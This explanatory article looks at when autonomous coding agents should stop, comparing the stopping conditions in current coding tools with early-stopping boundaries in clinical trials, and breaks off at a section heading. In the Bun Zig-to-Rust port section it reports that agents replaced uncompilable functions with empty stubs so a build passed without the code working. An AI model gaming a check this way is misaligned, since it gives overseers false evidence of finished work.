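# When Autonomous Coding Agents Should Stop and Return Control to People

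## Coding agents, clinical trials and the decision to stop

A coding agent is a language model that does software work on a computer, reading and changing files, running commands and acting on the results without a person directing each step. People now leave these agents alone for hours, sometimes days. An agent may need to stop because it has finished the job, is making no progress, is breaking things or has used up its budget. Doctors who run clinical trials face most of these situations too, and statisticians have spent half a century working out when a trial should end early. Their methods are a natural starting point for deciding when an agent should stop, though not all of them apply.

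### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold, passes it the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the output for the model's next reply, and enforces any limits on steps or spending. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, illustrates this loop in its developer documentation with a request to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first runs the tests through the scaffold, and three fail. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source and runs the tests again, and they all pass. Its final reply reports the fix in one line and contains no command, so the loop ends.

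Ordinarily, a coding agent stops when the model returns a response with no tool calls. The basic loop doesn't check whether the work is sound. Scaffolds can add limits and checks, which vary by product.

A step is one model call and the action it requests. Products often say "turn" instead, but a turn can include several actions, as in Anthropic's example, where the edit and the second test were in the same turn. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the stop. The patch is all the code changes that exist at a given moment in the run.

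Runs vary widely in length. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) gave seven leading models 100 change requests in large codebases. The median run took between 33 and 166 steps, depending on the model, and this had little relation to how well the model scored. The 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026) are far bigger. Attempts average 27.2 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and the longest used 877 million.

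Work on real products can run longer still. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript, had Claude translate the whole program from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) puts the original at 535,496 lines. The port took 11 days, with one engineer overseeing up to 64 agents at once, some writing code and others reviewing it. It cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has a stake in how the project is seen, but he is frank about what went wrong.

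Two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared a copy of the code began running version-control commands that interfered with one another's unsaved work. Sumner had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands, and the agents resumed. Later, when the goal was to get every part of the program to compile, agents replaced the functions that would not compile with empty stubs, which made the code compile without fixing those functions. Before merging the new code, Sumner waited for Bun's own test suite, with more than a million checks, to pass on all six platforms and confirmed by hand that the tests were running. Even so, 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and now did not) turned up, all since fixed. One came from a line that Rust keeps in debug builds but drops from release builds, so only the debug builds worked.

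### Tests the agent can see and tests it cannot

A self-test is a test that the agent runs itself and whose result it can read. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) count any command that runs the project's tests after the agent has changed something, and they treat it as a pass if the output reports passed tests and no failures. Self-tests are the main evidence an agent has that its patch works, but they are slightly suspect because the agent chooses which tests to run and may have written some of them.

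Researchers who want an independent verdict use hidden tests, which the agent never sees. Most of these come from SWE-bench and its descendants. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects, each built on a bug report or feature request that a developer had already dealt with. The agent gets the report or request and the code as it stood before the developer's fix. Graders then apply the agent's patch, which must pass every test in two groups. The first group failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. The second, usually larger (a median of 51 tests), checks that everything else still works.

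The best model in 2023 solved 1.96% of the problems. By February 2026, the top score was 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers had vetted, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Other versions cover more programming languages or harder work. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) contains 1,865 problems, some of which might take a professional several days.

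Hidden tests can also be flawed. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models did not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that required a detail missing from the problem statement, such as a function name. The company moved to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks broken, some because their tests were too limited to catch incomplete fixes, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. So when researchers report that a run succeeded, they mean that its patch passed the hidden tests, which is close to, but not the same as, showing that the software works.

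An agent in the middle of a run does not have even a flawed verdict of this kind. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) describes two hypothetical agents that make the same correct edit at step 10. One submits it immediately, while the other spends 40 more steps rerunning tests and reviewing its changes first. Both get the same credit. Some checking was reasonable, because neither agent knew at step 10 that the edit was correct, although in hindsight the second agent's extra steps were wasteful.

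### How a clinical trial ends early

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to two groups, called arms. One arm gets the new treatment and the other gets usual care or a placebo. Before the first patient enrols, the investigators write a protocol that fixes which outcome they will compare, how many patients they need and when they will examine the results before the planned end, at what are called interim looks. In large trials, an independent board usually reviews the results and advises whether to continue the trial.

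The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on what trial protocols should contain, lists benefit, harm and futility as grounds for stopping a trial early. Stopping for benefit means that the new treatment has proved so much better that it would be wrong to keep withholding it from the comparison group. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal after stroke that planned to enrol 690 patients. At the first interim analysis, when 174 patients had completed 90 days of follow-up, the advantage of clot removal crossed the boundary set in the protocol, and the investigators stopped enrolling. By then 221 patients had joined, and an analysis of all 221 found nearly the same effect.

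Futility is the opposite case, in which continuing is unlikely to show anything useful. Ciolino and colleagues give the example of SHINE, a trial of intensive blood-sugar control after stroke, which stopped after its fourth interim analysis with 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients enrolled. Of the patients under intensive control, 20.5% had a good outcome, compared with 21.6% under standard control, and enrolling the remaining 249 patients was not going to show a benefit.

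The criteria for stopping a trial for harm often differ from those for stopping it for benefit, and according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* they may not include a formal statistical threshold.

Investigators write all this down beforehand because early results fluctuate. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guideline on reporting trials, warns that investigators who look at the data whenever they please, after only a few patients, are likely to see a random extreme. But a protocol does not make the decision automatic. SHINE's futility boundaries were advisory, and the board could have overruled them on other grounds. *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* holds that no definitive set of rules could cover every circumstance.

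### Stopping rules and the two ways they go wrong

Whoever ends a run or a trial has to do it without knowing what would have come next. A stopping rule is a rule that respects this limit, and Yang and colleagues give a definition that makes it exact. Let h(k) stand for everything observed up to step k: the task, the agent's replies and the output of its commands. A stopping rule is a function d that takes h(k), and nothing else, and returns either "stop" or "continue". The run ends at the first step where the answer is "stop":

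τ = min { k : d(h(k)) = stop }

If the answer is never "stop", the run continues until it ends on its own. In a clinical trial, k counts the interim looks and h(k) contains the data from the patients so far.

Under this definition, "stop the first time a self-test passes" and "stop after 100 steps" are both stopping rules. "Stop after the last useful edit" is not, because nobody at step 30 can know whether a better edit will come at step 45. "Stop as soon as the patch passes the hidden tests" is not one either, because researchers may have those test results but the agent doesn't. Researchers do calculate what such hindsight rules would achieve, as an upper limit on what any usable rule could save.

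The definition makes it possible to test stopping rules on recorded runs. If a rule only monitors a run before stopping it, everything up to the stop happens just as it would have without the rule. Researchers can therefore take complete runs, cut each one where the rule would have stopped it, and grade the patch that existed at that point. Yang and colleagues did this with about 6,000 runs. Researchers need new runs to test an intervention that changes the run before the stop, for instance by asking the agent a question halfway through.

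A stopping rule can end a run that would have succeeded (a false stop) or let a run continue that will fail (a missed stop). Suppose that 60 of 100 runs would succeed if left alone, and that a rule stops 6 of those and 30 of the other 40. It has made 6 false stops and 10 missed stops. The false stops are 10% of the good runs but one in six of all stops, so how good the rule looks depends partly on the denominator. A rule that stops runs more readily will generally miss fewer failures but stop more runs that would have succeeded. Clinical trials face the same trade-off at a futility look, where, according to Ciolino and colleagues, the boundary should make stopping likely if the treatment has no effect and unlikely if it has one.

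False stops are also harder to notice than missed stops. A missed stop results in a failed run that the team can see and has paid for, but when a rule stops a run that would have succeeded, nobody sees the success. Without a replay study, a team could lose good runs to a bad rule for months and not know it.

### Stopping, pausing, asking and restarting

People say "the agent stopped" about several different events. When a run stops for good, a person gets whatever patch exists. When an agent pauses because it needs a fact or a decision that only a person can supply, the same run continues after the answer, and the agent keeps everything it had learned. Sumner's intervention two minutes into the Bun translation was close to a pause, because the work halted and then continued with changed instructions.

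Asking permission is narrower because the scaffold holds back only one action, such as deleting a directory, until a person approves it. A refusal does not end the run. In Anthropic's scaffold, the model receives the refusal as if it were the command's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

A restart ends one run and begins another on the same task. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, give the example of an agent that has used 20,000 tokens of a 75,000-token budget when a monitor (here a program that watches the run) rates its chances of success as poor. Restarting leaves 55,000 tokens for the new run and discards everything the agent had learned about the code. It is worthwhile only if a new run with 55,000 tokens is more likely to succeed than the old run with the same 55,000. A low chance of success for the old run is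 not enough to justify a restart, since the new run may face the same difficulty.

A second coding run can begin in seconds, whereas a second trial needs new patients and often years, so a false stop does less harm in coding when the task allows another try. A more fundamental difference is that a coding run has one outcome, which comes at the end, while a trial produces outcomes as it proceeds. Every patient who completes follow-up contributes one, so an interim look shows a smaller version of the final result. Before a coding run ends, an observer has self-tests, which the agent picked, and indirect signs such as repeated errors or a patch that keeps changing. A large trial also usually has outsiders review its interim results, while the plain agent loop leaves that judgment to the model that did the work.

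Anyone who runs an agent unattended still has to settle what evidence should be enough to end a run as finished, hopeless or harmful, and whether the agent, the scaffold, a separate monitor or a person should decide.

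## The stopping conditions in current coding tools

By default, most coding tools let the working model decide when a run is over. Users can add limits on steps, money, tokens or time. Some tools also catch an agent that repeats itself, or have a second model check the agent's claim to be finished. The makers document all of this, but they don't always use terms consistently. For example, one "turn" in Anthropic's `/goal` command can contain dozens of the "turns" that another Anthropic setting counts.

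### When the model stops calling tools

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and the Agent SDK lets developers run the same loop inside their own programs. Both end a run when the model replies without a tool call. The SDK then returns a result code, which is `success` for this kind of ending. The code indicates only how the loop ended, so a run would also return `success` if the agent replied "I could not reproduce the bug" without a tool call.

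Another field, `stop_reason`, records why the model stopped writing its last reply. Anthropic lists `end_turn` for a normal finish, `max_tokens` for a reply that hit the length limit and `refusal` for a request the model declined. A program that reads only the result code could mistake a refusal for finished work.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has much the same default. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex calls the model and carries out the actions in its output until the task is complete or the user cancels. In practice, the model decides when the task is complete.

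If nobody sets a limit, a Claude run continues until the model finishes on its own. Anthropic considers this fine for a well-defined task but warns that an open-ended request, such as "improve this codebase", can run for a long time. It recommends a budget for any agent in production.

Users can also write a stopping condition into the prompt, for example "stop if this needs a change to the database", but it may be lost in a long run because the SDK replaces older messages with a summary when the conversation gets too long for the model. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a project file called CLAUDE.md, which the SDK includes with every request.

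### Limits on steps

The Agent SDK limits the number of steps, which it calls turns, with `max_turns`. Anthropic's example of fixing a failing test file takes four turns, and the agent makes the edit and runs the tests again in the third. With a limit of two, the run would end before the edit. With a limit of three, the agent would fix the bug and see the tests pass, but the SDK would return `error_max_turns` and no closing message, because the final reply counts as a separate turn.

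The limit also may not cover a whole session. If another user message is waiting when the agent reaches the limit, the SDK starts on that message with the count reset to zero, but the spending total carries over.

Inspect, a model-testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, has two limits that are easy to confuse. The institute's *Setting Limits* explains that a turn limit counts model calls, while a message limit counts every message in the conversation, including the instructions and the output of each command. If a conversation opens with two messages and each step adds two more, one from the model and one from a tool, a limit of 30 messages allows 14 steps.

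Mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source scaffold, can limit both steps and cost. CooperBench, a benchmark for coding agents that work together, runs it with default limits of 100 steps and $1. How restrictive the step limit is depends on the model. In Pigott's tests on large codebases, the model with the longest runs had a median of 166 steps, so a limit of 100 would have cut off more than half of its attempts.

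### Limits on money and tokens

The SDK's `max_budget_usd` caps spending, including spending by subagents (further agents that the main one starts for parts of the job). A run can go slightly over the cap because the SDK can count a reply's cost only after the reply arrives. If a run has spent $4.95 of a $5 budget and the next reply costs 40 cents, the run ends at $5.35. Subagents still working at that moment can add a little more before Claude Code stops them. A run stopped by the cap ends with the result code `error_max_budget_usd`.

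A run that hits either limit returns its cost, turn count and session identifier, but no final answer. The developer can use the identifier to resume the session with everything the agent had learned.

Token limits depend heavily on which tokens they count. In each step the model reads the whole conversation again, so the total grows much faster than the conversation does. Suppose that each step adds 2,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 in the first step, 4,000 in the second and so on, and after n steps it has read

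2,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. By step 22 that comes to 506,000, although the conversation itself is only 44,000 tokens long. A limit of 500,000 on all tokens would therefore end the run at step 22, and doubling the limit would allow only ten more steps. Inspect counts all tokens unless told otherwise, but UK AISI also lets users count only what the model writes, or apply a formula such as one tenth of the input plus all of the output.

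OpenAI has been building a token budget for Codex. In June 2026, *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)* (rka-oai, 2026) defined a single budget for all the agents working on one job, with reminders after every tenth of it by default. A companion change, *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)* (rka-oai, 2026), has every agent record its token use in one shared ledger. Once the budget runs out, each agent's turn aborts the next time the agent reports its use. OpenAI's sample configuration file for Codex, *示例配置*, lists the feature as under development and off by default.

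Docker, whose software many developers use to run programs in isolation, has an agent product that can cap spending, tokens and working time. Docker's *Budget* makes every cap optional and sets none by default. A run that exceeds a cap stops with a message naming the limit it crossed.

### Limits on time

GitHub offers workflows in which an agent responds to events in a code repository, such as a new bug report. GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* sets a default limit of 20 minutes for the whole job. It suggests longer limits for projects that take longer to build, with 30 to 60 minutes for medium-sized projects and up to six hours, the maximum, for the largest. A difficult bug in a small project still gets 20 minutes unless someone changes the setting.

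Clock time also includes time when the agent isn't working, such as when it waits for a person to approve an action or for an overloaded server to respond. Inspect has a separate limit on working time that excludes these waits. However, UK AISI warns that Inspect can undercount working time because it may miss commands that run in the background, and advises always setting a clock limit as well. One of its examples sets a limit of ten minutes of working time and thirty minutes of clock time. It also limits any single command to three minutes so that one hung process can't use up all the time.

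### Repeated actions

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, includes a detector for stuck runs, and it is on by default. It looks at the history since the user's last message. OpenHands lists five patterns:

- the same action producing the same output at least four times
- the same action producing an error at least three times
- three or more messages from the agent in a row, with no input from the user and no meaningful progress
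- two actions, each with the same output every time, alternating for at least six cycles
- repeated errors because the conversation no longer fits in the model's context window.

When the detector finds one of these, it flags the conversation as stuck and can halt it.

Unlike the limits on steps, money and time, this rule depends on what the agent has been doing, but it only catches literal repetition. OpenHands compares the tool, the content of the action and the agent's accompanying thought, so an agent that retries the same failing command with a reworded thought each time would probably go undetected, as would one that tries a dozen different bad fixes. The detector could also stop an agent that is working correctly. For example, an agent that checks four times whether a long build has finished, and gets "still running" each time, may match the first pattern.

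OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, responds more gradually to what it calls doom loops. In its example configuration, the detector only records the repetition at two repeats. At three, the next step runs on a stronger model before the work returns to the cheaper one. At five, the detector blocks the repeated call, and at eight it stops the run. By default, two calls count as the same when all their inputs match, but developers can change how calls are compared and soften the response for tools that repeat harmlessly. The early stages make false stops less likely, since the agent gets several chances to break the pattern before the run ends.

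### Stop hooks

A hook is code that a user attaches to a particular moment in the loop. Claude Code runs a Stop hook when the agent has finished responding and is about to hand control back. The hook can let the agent stop, or block the stop and give a reason, which the agent receives as an instruction to continue. A team might use one to run the test suite and return any failures, so that the check doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work.

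If the tests can never pass, a hook like this could keep an agent going forever. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn after eight continuations in a row, but the count resets to zero whenever the agent calls a tool. The safeguard therefore stops an agent that keeps replying without doing anything, but not one that makes another useless edit each time the hook blocks it from stopping. Without a limit on steps or spending, that agent can continue indefinitely.

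Codex has Stop hooks too. In May 2026 they could only run scripts, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*, whereas Claude Code's can also use a model to decide whether the agent should stop.

### The /goal command in Claude Code

Anthropic's `/goal` command is a ready-made Stop hook of this second kind. The user types a condition of up to 4,000 characters, such as "all tests in test/auth pass", and the agent starts work. Each time it finishes a turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. Anthropic allows this evaluator three verdicts, each with a short reason:

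- **Not yet met.** The agent starts another turn, with the reason as guidance.
- **Met.** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- **Impossible.** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed.

Here, unlike in `max_turns`, a "turn" covers everything the agent does between receiving an instruction and trying to stop, which may be dozens of steps. The evaluator reviews the agent's decisions to stop and can overrule them, but it can't intervene while the agent is still calling tools, so an agent can pursue a hopeless idea for 200 steps before the evaluator reviews it. The command mainly guards against stopping too early.

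The evaluator also has no tools, so it can't open a file or run a test. It judges only what has appeared in the conversation. If the condition includes "no other test file is modified" and the agent never lists the files it has changed, the evaluator has little evidence to judge by. Anthropic recommends naming the proof in the condition, such as a clean `git status`, so that the agent has to produce it.

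Even good evidence can show only whether the agent met the condition the user set. The empty stubs from the Bun translation would have met a condition that required only a successful build.

Users can limit a goal by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". The agent reports its progress against the clause, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether it has been met, so the limit is less strict than `max_turns`, which the SDK enforces itself. If the user closes the session and resumes it later, Claude Code restores the goal but resets its own turn count, timer and spending total.

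Several other events can interrupt a goal. If the agent keeps answering the evaluator without using a tool for several turns, Claude Code returns control to the user with the goal still set. It clears the goal after errors that a person has to fix, such as a failed login or an exhausted credit balance. After a dropped connection, it retries up to three times before pausing, but it pauses immediately when the account reaches a usage limit.

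Claude Code skips the evaluation while a subagent or a background command is still running. After 30 minutes, it prompts the agent to check the running tasks and fix or stop any that are stuck. It repeats the prompt an hour later and then every two hours. If the session is idle, it starts at most three of these check-ins before waiting for the user. Anthropic added this cap in a later version.

### Goal mode in Codex

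OpenAI added its own `/goal` to Codex on 30 April 2026. Willison (2026) writes in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that Codex keeps looping until it judges that it has reached the goal or has used up the token budget, if the user has set one. It does this mainly through prompts that the scaffold inserts at the end of a turn. According to gihyo.jp (2026), the feature left its experimental stage on 21 May, with commands to pause, resume and clear a goal.

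OpenAI's Codex uses the goal text as both the starting prompt and the test of completion. The main difference from Anthropic's version is that Codex itself decides whether its work meets the goal, while Claude Code gives that decision to a model that didn't do the work.

Codex keeps a more detailed record of how a goal ended. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a programmer's analysis of the source code, lists separate states for goals that are complete, paused by the user, out of token budget, stopped by a usage limit, or blocked by an obstacle the agent couldn't resolve. The blocked state is useful to whoever picks up the work, since a blocked agent probably needs help, while one that ran out of tokens may only need more of them.

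### The tools side by side

| Tool and condition | What it measures | Default | What the user gets at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Agent SDK: reply with no tool call | The model's own decision to stop | On | Final message; the SDK also returns `success` |
| Agent SDK: `max_turns` | Steps | No limit | `error_max_turns`, no final answer, a session that can resume |
| Agent SDK: `max_budget_usd` | Dollars, including subagents | No limit | `error_max_budget_usd`, no final answer, a session that can resume |
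| Claude Code: `/goal` | Whether the conversation shows that the condition holds | Off until the user sets a goal | "Achieved" or "failed", with a reason for failure |
| Codex: task complete | The model's own decision to stop | On | Final message |
| Codex: goal mode | Codex's judgement of its work against the goal | Off until the user sets a goal | A goal marked complete, blocked or out of budget |
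| Codex: shared token budget | Weighted tokens across all agents | Off, under development | An aborted turn |
| OpenHands: stuck detector | Repeated actions, errors and messages | On | A conversation flagged as stuck, which may halt |
| Mini-SWE-agent, as CooperBench runs it | Steps and dollars | 100 steps, $1 | The run ends |
| Inspect: limits on a test | Time, working time, messages, steps, tokens or dollars | Left to the person running the test | A score for the work so far, nearly always "incorrect" |
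| Docker's agent: budget | Dollars, tokens or working time | No limit | A message naming the limit |
| GitHub's agent workflows: timeout | Minutes on the clock | 20 minutes | The job ends |

### Success, futility, harm and spent resources

Most of the stopping conditions in the table are resource limits, and they work well. They are easy to enforce and understand, and an agent can't get past the ones the scaffold enforces by arguing that it should continue.

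Current tools also provide several ways to judge success. At a minimum, the agent itself judges whether the work is done, and users can add a script or a second model to check. `/goal` and Stop hooks both fall into this category because they mainly keep a run going until there is some evidence that the work is done.

To limit harm, the tools mainly rely on blocking individual actions or holding them for a person's approval. None of the conditions in the table ends a run because the agent is doing damage.

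Current coding tools do little to detect when an agent's work is futile. The stuck detectors catch an agent that repeats itself, the evaluator behind `/goal` can declare a condition impossible, and Codex can mark a goal as blocked, but these are the extreme cases. An agent that tries one plausible fix after another and gets no closer to a working program doesn't trigger any repetition rule, and nothing in the table estimates its chance of success. Claude Code checks for lack of progress on a goal by looking at whether the agent has used any tools, so useless edits count as progress.

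People often use a step cap to fill this gap. UK AISI itself introduces Inspect's limits as a remedy for models that get stuck on a task "with no realistic prospect of completing it". But a cap is not a futility rule. A stopping rule may use everything observed up to step k, which the definition in the previous section calls h(k). A cap of 100 steps ignores all of it except the step number:

d(h(k)) = stop if k ≥ 100, otherwise continue

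Suppose two agents each start with ten failing tests. By step 100, the first has fixed nine of them, while the second has made no progress since step 15. A 100-step cap stops both, which may be too early for the first and is 85 steps late for the second. Raising the cap to 200 gives the first agent time to finish but lets the second waste another 100 steps. Lowering it to 50 saves money on the second but stops the first even earlier.

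The nearest equivalent to a step cap in a clinical trial is the planned number of patients. SHINE, the stroke trial, would have ended at that number whatever the results, but enrolment stopped early because of what its futility analysis showed. The comparison makes the cap look somewhat better than it is, because a trial that enrols all its patients has usually collected enough data to answer its question, while a coding run that reaches its cap may be unfinished.

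Teams can already add a real futility rule to Claude Code through a hook that runs after each batch of tool calls. The hook can end the loop before the next model call, so a script could review the evidence at every step that uses a tool. The script would need some way to tell a failing run from one that is only slow.

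## Repeated looks at accumulating evidence

A script that reviews a run after every tool call has many chances to be wrong. Take a check that is unreliable, perhaps because it depends on timing, so that a wrong patch passes it 5% of the time, independently on each try. An agent that runs the check once will accept a wrong patch 5% of the time. If it instead reruns the check until it passes, for up to twenty tries, the wrong patch gets through with probability

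1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

The rule "stop at the first pass" causes the problem, because it gives a wrong patch another try after every failure and ends the run after one lucky pass. The check itself is no worse than before. A rule that always ran the check twenty times and required at least four passes would let the same wrong patch through less than 2% of the time.

The 64% also applies if the agent edits the patch between tries, as long as every version is wrong and has an independent 5% chance of passing. If a test always gives the same result for the same code, the figure doesn't apply to repeated runs on an unchanged patch, because runs after the first add no evidence.

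### Five looks at a clinical trial

Investigators usually call a difference between two treatments significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When the treatments are equally good, chance alone produces a difference that large in 5% of trials. If the investigators test each time results come in from another fifth of the patients, and stop at the first significant result, the false-positive rate rises to about 14%.

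That is less than the 23% that five independent looks would give (1 − 0.95^5), because the looks overlap. The fifth look includes all the patients from the fourth, so a trial with an unremarkable result at the fourth will probably have one at the fifth too. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published a way to calculate such probabilities, and in 1974 McPherson showed doctors what they meant in practice. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, his example had ten unadjusted looks, which raised a 5% error rate to nearly 20%. Testing at the 1.07% level at each look brought it back to 5%.

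False positives matter more when few of the treatments under test work. In *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976) imagined 1,200 small trials, 200 of a treatment that prevents a third of deaths and 1,000 of one that does nothing. Small trials miss most real effects, so only about 50 of the 200 would reach significance, along with at least 50 of the 1,000. About half of the positive results would therefore be wrong even without repeated looks. Five unadjusted looks would raise the number of false positives towards 140. Peto and colleagues point out that true positives would also increase, but by a smaller proportion.

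### Group-sequential boundaries

One solution is to test only once, at the end, but then patients may go on receiving the worse treatment long after it is clear which one is better. Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in Design and Analysis of Clinical-Trials*, considered fixed-size trials unethical for this reason, and thought that testing after every patient was often impracticable. As a compromise, he proposed testing after each of several equal groups of patients, using a stricter threshold than 1.96.

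DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, set out the mathematics. Let Z\*(j) be the difference between the two arms in group j alone, divided by its standard error. The test statistic at look k combines all the groups so far:

Z(k) = [Z\*(1) + … + Z\*(k)] / √k

Dividing by √k keeps the variance at 1, so the same scale applies at every look. If the treatment has no effect, Z(k) averages zero throughout. If it shifts each group's statistic by an average of Δ, then Z(k) averages Δ√k, so a real effect becomes easier to detect as the trial continues.

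The information fraction, t, is the share of the planned evidence that has arrived. In a trial that compares averages, it is the number of patients observed divided by the number planned. In a survival trial, it is roughly the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end, because patients who are still alive add little to the comparison. The correlation between the statistics at two looks is the square root of the ratio of the earlier information fraction to the later one. With five equal groups, the correlation is √(0.2/1), or 0.45, between the first and last looks and 0.89 between the last two.

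From these correlations a statistician can calculate the chance of crossing a boundary for the first time at each look when the treatment does nothing. Those chances add up to the trial's overall false-positive rate, and the statistician raises the critical values until the total is 5%. Many sets of values satisfy this condition. Three are in common use, shown here for five equally spaced looks and a two-sided 5% error rate:

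| Look | Information fraction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

The trial stops if Z(k) is at least this far from zero in either direction.

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's, from 1979, starts very high and falls to 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k. A statistic of 2.5 at the second look would end the trial under Pocock's rule but not under O'Brien-Fleming or Haybittle-Peto. The drawback is that Pocock's rule is stricter at the final look, where a statistic of 2.2 would be significant only under the other two. Because O'Brien-Fleming's final boundary is so close to the ordinary 1.96, a trial that uses it needs hardly any extra patients.

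The Haybittle-Peto boundary is less formal. Peto and colleagues suggested stopping early only for an extreme result, such as a chi-square of 9 (three standard errors), and otherwise running an ordinary test at the end. Later accounts give different thresholds. DeMets and Lan give 3.5 standard errors as an example, while the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* uses a p-value of 0.001, which corresponds to 3.29. With a threshold of three standard errors, the overall error rate is slightly above 5%, but Peto and colleagues thought this usually needed no correction.

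The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial randomised 3,837 patients to propranolol or a placebo and used an O'Brien-Fleming boundary with seven planned looks. The test statistic came close to the boundary at the fifth look and reached 2.82 at the sixth, above the critical value of 2.23. The board still debated at length, because stopping would leave open whether the drug helped for five years or more. It then ended the trial almost a year early.

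### Looks at unplanned times

The method assumed that the trial's board would meet after equal numbers of deaths, but critics pointed out that it had met when members' calendars allowed. It was also unclear how the board should have handled an extra meeting. *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) solved both problems with a function α(t), which the investigators choose before the trial. The function sets how much of the allowed error they may have spent by information fraction t, starting at zero and reaching the full amount, α, at t = 1.

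At each look, the statistician finds the critical value that makes the chance of crossing now, having not crossed before, equal to

α(t now) − α(t at the previous look)

The calculation needs the times of past looks but not the times or number of future ones. Lan and DeMets offer one function that behaves like O'Brien-Fleming and another that behaves like Pocock:

α₁(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

α₂(t) = α ln[1 + (e − 1)t]

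Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the point that a normal variable exceeds with probability α/2. With five equally spaced looks, α₁ gives critical values of 4.90, 3.35, 2.68, 2.29 and 2.03, which are close to the O'Brien-Fleming column in the table.

Suppose a trial allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly claiming that the treatment works, and its board unexpectedly asks to see the data for the first time at the halfway point. Under α₁, the board may spend about 0.15 percentage points of that error at this look, which puts the critical value at 2.96. If it meets again at 70% of the information, it may spend another 0.6 points. Under α₂, it would spend 62% of the total at the halfway look, with a critical value of only 2.16, and have much less left for later looks.

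A board could try to abuse this freedom by scheduling extra looks whenever the result nears the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that more than doubling the frequency of looks in response to a strong trend has very little effect on the error rate under either function. A board that deliberately exploited the schedule could at worst double the error rate, but only with an unusual spending function.

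### Checking after every observation

An agent's scaffold could check the evidence after every step, but Pocock's approach does not extend to checking that often. In the standard mathematical model, a statistic monitored continuously from the start is certain to cross any constant critical value, however high, even if the treatment does nothing.

E-processes are a way to measure evidence that allows unlimited checking. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, explain them as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the treatment does nothing. Patients arrive in pairs, one from each arm, and before each pair the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the money on the treated patient doing better. Let D be 1 if only the treated patient responds, −1 if only the other one does, and 0 if both or neither do. After n pairs the gambler has

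E(n) = (1 + λD₁)(1 + λD₂) … (1 + λDₙ)

If the treatment does nothing, D is as likely to be 1 as −1, so each factor averages exactly 1 and the gambler has no way to get ahead on average. If the treatment works, the money tends to grow. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits how often luck alone can make the gambler rich:

P(E(n) ≥ 1/α at any time n) ≤ α, if the treatment does nothing

To see why, imagine the gambler quits on reaching $40. Quitting early can't turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the average takings are still at most $1. If more than one gambler in 40 reached $40, the average would be more than $1. A trial that stops when E(n) reaches 40 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 2.5%, however often anyone looks and for whatever reason.

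Sokolova and Sokolov give the example of a cancer drug that is expected to raise the response rate from 20% to 35%. The best stake is about 37% of the money. A pair in which only the treated patient responds multiplies the money by 1.37, and a pair in which only the control patient responds multiplies it by 0.63. These make up 28% and 13% of all pairs, so the logarithm of the money grows by about 0.028 per pair on average, and reaching $40 takes roughly ln(40)/0.028, or 131 pairs.

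The same idea can fix the opening example. Suppose a correct patch passes the unreliable check 90% of the time and a wrong one 5%. The agent starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.90/0.05 = 18 after each pass and by 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105 after each failure, and accepts the patch when the score reaches 20. For a wrong patch, the factors average 0.05 × 18 + 0.95 × 0.105, which is 1. The agent can therefore rerun the check any number of times, and the chance that it will ever accept this wrong patch is at most 5%, compared with 64% after twenty tries under the first-pass rule. One pass raises the score only to 18, but two in a row raise it to 324, and a correct patch passes its first two checks 81% of the time.

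### What e-processes cost in power

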